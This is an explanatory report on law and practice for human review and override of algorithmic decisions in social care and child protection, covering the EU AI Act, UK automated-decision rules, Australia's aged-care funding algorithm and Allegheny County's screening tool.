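At least one group of developers has concluded that its tool is outside Annex III. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background*, from a project on fairness in AI, finds that a system for detecting child neglect does not directly affect people in the areas the annex lists. If parents suffer as a result, for instance because social services become involved, the project expects that this will usually be warranted, as long as the flags are correct and staff use them responsibly. That assumption leaves out most of the problem, because workers need authority to override the system when its flags are wrong.

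Municipalities have already developed the kind of tool this gap concerns. According to Fast Lappalainen, in *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence*, the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe had a model for predicting maltreatment ready in 2018, and Norrtälje in Sweden launched a tool in 2020 that analysed the text of earlier referrals. Many such projects have since ended, but the AI Act does not clearly classify a new one as high-risk.

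The European Commission could close part of the gap without new legislation. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission may add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. To add child-protection screening, the Commission would have to argue that it belongs under access to public services. Many member states told the Commission in 2025 that they saw no need to change the list yet, mainly because the rules had not started to apply.

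The duties for Annex III systems do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that later date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A council that installs a home-care tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm briefing, notes that the substantive obligations have not changed apart from the timetable.

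Agencies must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which originally required agencies to ensure that these staff understood AI well enough. The Commission's guidelines on classification are not yet final. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Even the final version will be the Commission's interpretation and not law.

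### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation may now fully automate many significant decisions if it tells the people affected about those decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

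The Act also provides a test that EU law lacks. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes using a person's data to predict their behaviour. A risk score for a family is profiling, so an agency that relies on one has more to prove about what its staff contributed to the decision.

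The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, is responsible for defining "meaningful" in terms an agency can check. It put its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. People who designed the system do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work before any real case arose. On this view, the officials who choose a threshold score are not taking part in the decision about each family that scores above it.

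The reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which was written for employers. Applied to social work, this would rule out an arrangement in which an assessor can only comment on a result the software has already issued. A right to escalate might be enough if the manager can change the result before it takes effect, though the manager's involvement would then count, rather than the assessor's.

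Article 22B limits the more permissive rules by generally barring solely automated decisions that rely on health data, ethnic origin or other sensitive information. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, and decisions that are in the substantial public interest and either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This limit matters a great deal in social care, because a file on an older person's care needs is largely about health, and a child-protection file often contains a parent's medical history. A council that cannot show meaningful human involvement will therefore usually need one of the exceptions. Safeguarding might well qualify as a substantial public interest, but the council would still have to identify the law that authorised the automated decision.

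Agencies do not seem to apply the test reliably. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May to accompany the draft, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Policies, formulas and the duty to listen

Long before councils used risk scores, English public law held that a public body with discretion must not fetter it by applying a fixed rule where the law requires it to consider each case. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and wanted investment grants for them. The ministry had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords held that a department with a great many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with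 something new to say. The company lost because officials had listened to its case before refusing the grants.

Under this principle, a council may adopt a score threshold, expect staff to follow it and depart from it only rarely. It may not tell staff that nothing an applicant says could make a difference. The front-line worker need not have the power to depart from the threshold, because the discretion belongs to the council and a manager may exercise it. But if the worker is the only person who hears the applicant, she needs at least a way to pass on what she has heard.

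*Lavender v Minister of Housing*, a planning case from 1970, is closer to routine deference to an algorithm. The minister had to decide whether a company could extract gravel from farmland, and his policy was to refuse if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who automatically adopts a vendor's software output is open to the same objection, since a vendor has less claim to decide than a fellow minister. The rule against fettering discretion applies only where the official has discretion, so an official who applies a result validly fixed by legislation does not breach it.

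The English statutes on care leave a good deal to judgment. Under section 9 of the Care Act 2014, a council must assess any adult who appears to have needs for care and support. It must involve the person in the assessment and consider how those needs affect their well-being and what they want to achieve in daily life. Section 1 requires councils to have regard to all of an individual's circumstances. Under national criteria set by regulations, an adult is eligible if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as washing or preparing food, and this has a significant impact on their well-being. A tool can count the outcomes, but somebody must judge whether the impact on this person is significant. Once the needs are found eligible, the council generally has to meet them and cannot refuse because money is short, whether the decision comes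 from a tool or a worker.

In 2012, in *KM v Cambridgeshire County Council*, the UK Supreme Court considered a council's use of a points system to estimate a care budget for a severely disabled man. The case was decided under the legislation that preceded the Care Act. Lord Wilson accepted the estimate as a starting point, but the council then had to cost the services the man needed in reasonable detail to judge whether the sum was too high, too low or about right. The man lost on the facts, but the judgment is still a helpful model for overriding a formula because it requires the result to be compared with a separate costing of the services needed.

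In child protection, section 47 of the Children Act 1989 requires a council to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The council decides which enquiries are necessary and must find out the child's wishes and feelings as far as is practicable. If a caller's account gives reasonable cause, this duty applies even when an algorithmic tool produces a low risk score. A high score does not obviously create reasonable cause on its own, because it may reflect only a statistical resemblance to other families and no fact about what has happened to this child. To comply with the Act, someone at the council must be able to decide against the tool in both situations.

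### Answering personally for the decision

These duties fall mainly on the council, but social workers in England also answer individually to Social Work England, which registers them and can remove them from practice. Its 2019 professional standards hold social workers accountable for the quality of their practice and for their decisions. They must draw on a range of sources when they assess risk, and record how they reach decisions. These requirements apply whether or not they use software. A social worker who wrote only that the tool had rated a child low-risk would not have explained how she reached her own decision.

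The standards give a worker grounds she can cite for resisting a recommendation she thinks is wrong, but not the power to change it. If the council's software locks the result, she can still object in writing and go to her manager. The law comes closest here to the moral crumple zone that Elish described, because the regulator can discipline the social worker but has no comparable power over the employer that gave her 40 cases to approve in a morning. A fair disciplinary panel would consider those conditions, but she would still have to go through the disciplinary process.

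### State law in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to have a person review an automated decision, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process provides a narrower protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before an impartial decision-maker before officials stopped their payments. Disabled people in Arkansas later went to court over an algorithm that had cut their home care. A hearing lets recipients challenge a decision that officials have already proposed, but it does not require the agency to let its assessors change the algorithm's result beforehand.

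Child-protection workers' discretion to override algorithmic recommendations comes mostly from state law. In Pennsylvania, allegations of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, fall under the Child Protective Services statutes. Allegheny County explains that staff must investigate all of these allegations, and that an investigation may put a perpetrator on a state registry. Reports of other concerns, such as neglect or truancy, fall under the General Protective Services statutes, and staff may screen them out at their discretion. These general protective reports made up 82 percent of referrals after the county introduced its tool.

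The screener Timothy Byrne could weigh his doubts against a score of 19 only because the law did not require an investigation. If the preschool teacher had reported that the man had beaten the girl, the law would have required one, even with a score of 1. How a screener classifies a call can therefore matter more than the score. If she records an ambiguous remark as an allegation of abuse, an investigation becomes mandatory, and neither her judgment nor the score can change that.

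For reports in the larger group, the law allows an override but does not specify how easy it must be. The county has decided part of what the law leaves open through its presets, which are its own policy. Another Pennsylvania county could leave every such report to the screener. The state's division of reports requires neither arrangement, so the county can also reduce its staff's discretion without waiting for the legislature.

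Some states have begun to require human decisions in particular fields. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make that decision. The tool must also take account of the patient's own history rather than rely solely on group data. This rule is stronger than a right to override, because the software's refusal has no effect until a professional adopts it. However, it does not apply to decisions about families reported to child-protection hotlines.

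### A worker who agrees every time

Suppose a social worker approves the recommended number of home-care hours for 200 older people. She spends two minutes on each, about as long as the Colorado teams took to discuss a report, and never changes a result. None of the rules above sets a minimum review time or override rate, and she might have considered every recommendation and agreed with it. So a court or regulator would first have to establish what she actually did.

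Her record is useful evidence if there are enough cases. If the tool is wrong one time in ten and a reviewer paying some attention would notice only a quarter of the errors, she would override about one recommendation in 40. The chance that she would override none is 0.975 to the power of the number of cases. For 10 cases that is 78 percent, so a record with no overrides means very little. For 200 cases it is less than 1 percent, so if she has overridden none, either the tool is much better than assumed or she is hardly checking it. The agency could find out which by asking experienced staff to reassess a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendations.

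If the worker was hardly checking and her agency is in an EU member state, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies already, because her approval adds nothing to the automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment makes it difficult to argue that the score was only preparation for a decision. The agency would need national legislation that authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards. It could be acting unlawfully even if none of the 200 people complained. Under the AI Act, the agency would also have to show from December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system, that she had the competence, authority and support to disagree. A manager who had set the two-minute limit would struggle to show that she had that support.

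In England, the ICO's criteria would raise much the same questions about her training and her power to change the hours before they took effect. If her involvement was not meaningful, the health data in the files would make the decisions unlawful unless an exception applied. Under the Care Act, it would also matter what happened before the file reached her. If a colleague had visited each person, discussed what they wanted and costed the care, two minutes might be enough for a final check. If the only assessment was a form scored by the software, the council would probably have failed in its duty however long she spent. A person who went to court would usually win a fresh decision rather than extra hours, and the council could lawfully reach the same figure again if it considered the case properly.

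On a hotline in Pennsylvania, the same worker would break state law the first time she followed a low score and screened out a report of sexual abuse. If all 200 reports concerned truancy or neglect, the statute would allow her to screen them out, and no general federal rule would require her to show that she had thought about them.

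## Systems that forbid staff to change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level for older people in Australia who qualify for Support at Home, the national programme that pays for care in their own homes. By law, the assessor who has met the person may not recommend a different level, and the official who signs the decision may not approve one. Staff could override the result before that date, and the dispute over the change has left an unusually detailed public record.

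### The assessment and the algorithm

The federal government pays outside organisations to assess older people. In December 2024 it awarded them five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Their staff include nurses, occupational therapists, physiotherapists and social workers, along with assessors without clinical qualifications who see people with simpler needs. The ban on overrides therefore applies to social workers along with the other assessors, and the published figures do not show social workers separately.

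An assessor works through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a long digital questionnaire, with the older person. Officials told a Senate hearing, covered in Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that this can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. Assessors do about 24 percent of assessments by telephone. The assessor can add any of 11 validated tests of things such as memory, mobility and depression. The assessor then runs the algorithm, which assigns a funding level or finds the person ineligible for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs support. A second person, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision.

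Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. The first covers what the person can do unaided. The second covers how far existing help meets the person's needs, so a woman who cannot shower alone may score differently if her daughter comes every morning. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. Regulations set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations that use past cases to estimate how much each factor should add.

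Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the senators that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. If the daughter says she is exhausted and may stop coming, her remark can affect the advice her mother receives but not her mother's funding. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, one of the officials, called them a "check and balance" and said they confirm that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that it represents the person accurately.

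### What the pilot tested

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result. A national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. Officials later relied heavily on that number. In October 2025, they drafted an answer to the question of how they knew the algorithm would produce the right outcome, and it began with the 22,000 assessments.

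Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, had reached a much narrower conclusion. Its report, which the department released, considered whether the data were complete and reliable enough to build a classification system, but did not examine the model. The consultants mainly envisaged a system that would run alongside funding assessments in its first year without directly determining funding, and they thought this trial period prudent. Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They understood that the department would test the model substantially first, and that the results would inform how far a person kept final responsibility.

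The trial also produced little data on some problems. Assessors used each of two incontinence scales and a depression scale in under 3 percent of the 22,000 assessments, or at most about 660 times. That was probably appropriate, since assessors use these scales only when a person meets set criteria, but it left far fewer cases from which to learn how much such problems add to someone's needs. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Two years later, officials decided that assessors could not override the algorithm for First Nations people either, and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

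In *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, the opposition MP Webster says officials confirmed that the version of the algorithm in use had no live trial before it began making decisions. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the department had a great deal of questionnaire data but had not first run the final algorithm, under the new law, on cases where somebody could check the result before it took effect.

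### How the department closed the override

Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, a delegate must choose a person's level using the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level. Officials read the two sections together to mean that a delegate could approve only the level the algorithm produced. On that reading, a delegate who approved a higher level would be acting without legal authority, however good her reasons, and could not rely on the rule against fettering discretion.

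That reading may well be right, but it depends on the rules as well as the Act. Section 78 leaves the method to the rules, which could apparently have made a professional's judgment part of it, but the government chose to prescribe criteria that did not include such judgment.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors about the restriction through a new edition of their manual, due out on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. Officials described the change as a clarification, but a question drafted for calls to assessment organisations began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The new edition allowed assessors to override the result only to recommend residential care or one of a few short-term services, such as end-of-life care or care after a hospital stay. They were not to override it to move someone from level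 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

The override button stayed because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. Another drafted question and answer dealt with assessors who overrode a classification anyway. The software would prompt them for a reason, and from 1 November the department would monitor how often staff used the function and raise improper use with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. The software apparently did not stop assessors from trying an override outside the permitted cases, but they had no legal authority to make one, and their employers had government contracts to protect.

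The department could have used the reasons that assessors typed into that box to work out where to look for a fault in the algorithm, for example if many assessors had tried to raise the level of people with the same combination of problems. Officials planned to monitor the algorithm's results and invited feedback, but the drafted answer treats an override outside the guidance as something for the employer to correct.

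### When the government decided

Medical Republic reports that officials at the Senate hearing traced the decision to remove the override to the preparation of the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before assessors lost that power. But in the answer it quotes, Greg Pugh, the senior official in charge of home support, connected the budget with the decision to use an algorithm. When senators asked who had removed the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government".

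Documents from the following year suggest that the matter was still open. Departmental guidance from May 2025 still described an override. In mid-October, officials were exchanging emails headed "Dot points on override" and drafting a notice about changes to the manual, including the limits on overriding. The heavily redacted papers show that the instruction to assessors dates from October 2025, but not when the decision behind it was made. Most likely, ministers settled on an algorithm in early 2024, the 2025 rules made its result binding, and officials worked out what this meant for the override only in the last weeks. It is also possible that ministers had decided everything in 2024 and the guidance lagged behind.

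The Aged Care Guide reports from a later Senate hearing that providers and consumer advocates were not consulted before the override was removed.

### The case for a fixed result

Pugh told senators that the old system "wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs had received vastly different outcomes, he said, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had approved 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions they had approved up to 60 percent at that level. Some people received more than they needed, and $4 billion in allocated funds had accumulated unspent.

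The argument from consistency is stronger here than on a child-protection hotline because assessors are dividing a limited budget, so generosity towards one person can lengthen another's wait. But Pugh's figures don't show whose judgments were wrong. A jurisdiction with many level-four approvals might have lenient assessors or sicker applicants. Money can go unspent because people were given too much or because they couldn't find a care worker to hire.

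The government also presented the new assessment system as a way to shorten waits. According to the Australian National Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and those outside hospitals waited an average of 53.5 days. Webster still put the queue at about 100,000 in mid-2026. The ban on overrides could not have shortened waits much, because the assessor still has to spend up to three hours on the questionnaire, while changing the result takes minutes.

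In response to the complaint that they had sidelined professionals, officials pointed to the questionnaire. Pugh said the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it", and assessors use their clinical judgment to enter it. This is a fair description of their work. An assessor needs experience to tell whether a proud man who says he manages his own meals really does, and his level may depend on the answer. But the assessor can't change the overall result if it doesn't make sense.

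The department's last safeguard is reconsideration, which an older person or a registered supporter can request within 28 days of receiving notice of a decision. The reviewer is presumably bound by the same rules as the delegate, so reconsideration is mainly a way to find wrong answers or procedural mistakes.

### What the complaints and reviews reveal

Critics say the algorithm often gives people too little support. Some older people have left an assessment with less support than they had before. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers see many clients and are well placed to spot mistakes, but they also earn more when clients receive higher funding. A collection of bad cases also cannot show how common they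 are.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 validated tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Independent errors partly cancel out in a total, while errors in the same direction, such as those caused by people playing down their difficulties, add up. The article also objects that no studies show how well integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. This objection is harder to answer, because without such studies neither side can say how good the algorithm is.

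The review figures look like a substitute, and both sides have cited them. At the hearing that Medical Republic covered, Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025, finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent of those finalised. Later figures in the Aged Care Guide, apparently for the same kind of request, look much worse for the department. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Another 215 requests had been withdrawn, and 102 came from people without legal standing to make them.

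| How one counts the later figures | Changed | Total | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only requests that a reviewer decided | 132 | 224 | 59% |
| All requests, including withdrawn and invalid ones | 132 | 541 | 24% |

The comparable rise is from 13 percent to 24 percent if the earlier 181 included withdrawn requests, and to 59 percent if it did not. In both cases reviewers changed many decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that works as intended whenever staff fill it in properly. The algorithm was not necessarily at fault, though, because reviewers may have changed decisions after finding that assessors had entered information incorrectly.

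These percentages also aren't error rates for the whole programme. People ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so their cases are worse than average. But many others with a bad result will never ask, and they may be ill, not know that a different level was possible, or fear losing what they have. Webster reports that requests rose nearly sixfold in a year. A new programme and heavy press coverage could explain some of that rise, though probably not all of it.

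The most useful figure would have been how often delegates disagreed with the algorithm. Senators asked for it, and the officials could not say.

### From an investigation to a Senate vote

Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

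Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it at the start of July with only the governing Labor Party opposed. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the result if she believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the agency had used the tool, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026).

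As Aged Care Insite describes it, this override can only raise the algorithm's result. That fits the complaint most people were making, and it reflects a view that leaving a frail person without care is worse than overpaying. It would not correct cases in which the algorithm gives too much. It would also bring back some of the variation that worried the government, always by increasing spending. This makes Labor's resistance easier to understand, even for someone who thinks it was mistaken.

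The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, made a concession on the same day that the vote was reported. He promised a new layer of intervention, with disputed results going to the System Governor, an office held by the department's head under the Act (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government would work out the details over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review, and *'Damning admission'* (SBS News, 2026) reported that the concession had not quelled the anger. In September a separate private member's bill sought transparency, human oversight and review rights for automated decisions across federal services (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). Robodebt was the automated scheme that had pursued welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe.

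On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). One recommendation was about explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and the other was about independent auditing. The Ombudsman said that unless the department became more transparent, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" because outside experts could examine it, but they would have needed the equations to do so. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a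 result.

The investigation criticised the lack of any remedy when the algorithm's results are wrong. It did not test whether, or how often, they were clinically wrong. The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. This is broader than the Senate's bill, since a delegate could in principle use it to raise or lower a result. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower plan for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due in the first half of that year.

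A Senate inquiry was running at the same time, with a reporting date of 24 November 2026 (Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*, 2025). On 29 November, Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reported that a Senate committee's interim report had called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. Yesil's short post also reports a finding that faulty scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals and residential homes too early, but it gives no numbers. The prohibition was still in force at the start of December.

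### Correcting the answers, or sending the case upward

The department had meanwhile introduced its own fix. Until the middle of 2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, even if she later noticed a mistake. Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes training materials under which a delegate could return an assessment for amendment from 29 June. The assessor would correct it, the algorithm would run again, and the delegate would see both the old and the new result. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that saved the department from admitting to a problem.

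An assessor might record that a man with early dementia climbs the stairs safely, then hear from his wife, who washes and dresses him, that he has had two recent falls. Editing the answer works well here, and better than an override, because the file will be right at his next assessment and another man with the same history would get the same level.

Suppose every answer in a man's assessment is accurate, but the resulting level pays for far less help than he and his wife need. His wife has a bad heart and has told the assessor that she can't go on. The assessor put this in the free-text notes, which the algorithm does not use. The assessor could record his needs as less well met than they are today, reasoning that they soon will be, and the delegate's screen would show whether that was enough to raise the level. Some assessors would call this an honest reading of a fragile arrangement, and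 others would call it cheating. Dutch researchers described officials doing much the same when software took over their decisions. The department could end up with assessors who distort the facts to reach a level they were not allowed to recommend openly.

Escalation could help this couple if the person who decides the escalated case has the power to set a different level. The Ombudsman found that current law gives assessors no such power, so escalation will probably be of little use unless the rules change. A small central team handling these cases would treat similar ones more consistently than hundreds of assessors could, and it could notice when the same fault kept recurring. But its members would not have met the couple, so they would depend on what the assessor wrote, and the couple would have to wait while they read it.

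"Exceptional circumstances" is also an awkward test for a faulty algorithm. If the third layer gives too little weight to dementia, thousands of people will have levels that are too low, and none of their cases will be exceptional. An override would let assessors correct their own clients' results, although unevenly, since only some would notice the pattern. Yesil rightly points out that an override leaves the flaw in the software. The independent review is the better place to fix it, but a report in 2027 comes late for someone who needs help washing this month.

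### Disability budgets and Arkansas

Australia is planning a similar change for disabled people. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes how the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds their support, is moving towards planning tools that generate a budget by computer after a needs assessment. The agency that runs the scheme says that its staff will approve the budgets. Aged-care delegates also approve classifications, so the promise of staff approval does not establish whether staff may replace a budget with another figure, or on what grounds.

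In 2016, the US state of Arkansas stopped letting nurses use their judgment to set weekly home-care hours for disabled and older people under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state gave that task to an algorithm that sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and the nurse who assessed her could not restore the hours.

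Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state on behalf of people who had lost care. The litigation exposed mistakes that the nurses could not correct, including an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs, and in 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm. The courts acted because the agency had adopted the new method without proper public notice, and they did not hold that a nurse must be able to override a formula.

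An Australian challenger could not easily use that argument, because the government put the criteria for each level into published rules. The argument might work against the equations in the third layer, which the rules leave out. No court appears to have considered whether a calculation that is not in the law can bind an assessor.

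## What agency records show about overrides

Unlike the Australian department, Allegheny County has published how often staff accepted its tool's default, and outside researchers have compared tens of thousands of the county's decisions with the tool's scores. The researchers' results describe past practice, since the decisions date from 2010 to March 2021 and several of the best-known findings concern a version of the tool that the county replaced in 2018.

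### From the score to the default

A call screener checks the caller's details against official databases and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool then produces a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' April 2024 description, the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of the report.

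The original version ran from August 2016 to November 2018, when the county replaced it with a second version. The county also dropped the tool's other prediction, the chance of another report, because a family could score high on it for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. A third version followed in July 2019 and was still the most recent when Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan described it in a 2023 working paper, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Their final article, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (July 2026), describes the tool as part of the county's current screening process.

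When the high-risk or low-risk protocol sets a default decision, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of a number. The original version had only one such default, a "mandatory screen-in" label for reports with a removal score of 18 or more. A supervisor could still screen these reports out after documenting the reasons. The county added a low-risk default in November 2018, which at first covered only about 4 percent of reports, and widened it to its present limits in October 2019.

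A supervisor reviews every screening recommendation. According to the working paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff also needed a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk report, but not to screen in a low-risk one. This extra step protects against missed cases rather than needless investigations.

When staff screen a report in, the investigator never sees the tool's score. An investigator's conclusion that a family needs services is therefore a useful but partial check on the screening decision.

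### How often staff accepted the default

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of the reports that the tool had marked for automatic screen-in, according to Allegheny County. They overrode the default in the other 39 percent, even though the label included the word "mandatory".

Other studies of the same label in roughly the same years reported different figures. They include *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) and a paper by a separate team, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

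| Source | Period | What it counts | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Dec 2016 – Nov 2018 | Reports marked for automatic screen-in | 61% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Dec 2016 – Jul 2018 | 1,494 reports that displayed the label | 63% |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Aug 2016 – Dec 2017 | Reports that displayed the label | 66% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Aug 2016 – May 2018 | Children whose recalculated score met the threshold | 79% |

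The last figure counts children, so a family with five children weighs five times as much as a family with one. It also relies on scores that the county recalculated after discovering a software fault. Some of these children would therefore have received the label only after the recalculation, and their screeners would have had no default to override. Depending on the source, the override rate for the same label in the same county is 21 percent or 39 percent.

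A concurrence rate includes decisions that staff would have made without the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* applied the threshold to reports from before August 2016, when screeners had no scores. They had screened in 58 percent of the reports that would have carried the label, compared with 71 percent after the tool arrived. That is about 13 more investigations per 100 reports at this level, far fewer than a concurrence rate of 61 or 71 percent might suggest. Staff continued to investigate around 45 percent of all reports, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has the staff for, so investigating more high-scoring families meant investigating fewer others.

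In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults under the current protocols, but it gave no rate. The county's second outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, covers the 17 months to March 2021. It found that staff had become substantially more likely to screen in children under the high-risk protocol. But the evaluators compared those months with the period before the county had any tool, so their result does not show whether supervisors accepted the default more often than in 2018.

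### Fewer than one in a hundred

Poland's former system for profiling jobseekers had a far lower override rate. From 2014, local employment offices had to assign each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions, and an adviser could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

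An override rate that low limits how many errors the advisers can have corrected. If the computer gave 10 percent of people the wrong profile, advisers who changed at most 1 percent of all profiles would have left at least nine-tenths of those errors in place, even if every change was right. An agency with such a rate can't credibly present its staff as a strong safeguard unless it can also show that the tool is rarely wrong.

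The rate does not show how many profiles were wrong, or why advisers left them unchanged. They may have agreed with the computer, lacked the time to question it or worried about having to justify a change. Some may have changed an answer rather than the profile, which the official count would not have included.

Allegheny County's much higher rate is evidence that its supervisors were able and willing to refuse a default, but not that they refused the right ones. To learn whether they did, researchers needed cases in which they knew the tool had made a mistake.

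### When the software showed the wrong score

A fault in the county's software produced such cases. When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no record of a particular kind, so the screener saw a score based on incomplete data. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the county did not fix the fault until February 2019, and screeners had not known about it. Screeners could still open the databases and read the correct records.

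In the 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the score each screener had seen with the score the model would have produced from the right data. They excluded reports that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports covering 27,575 child records. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was right.

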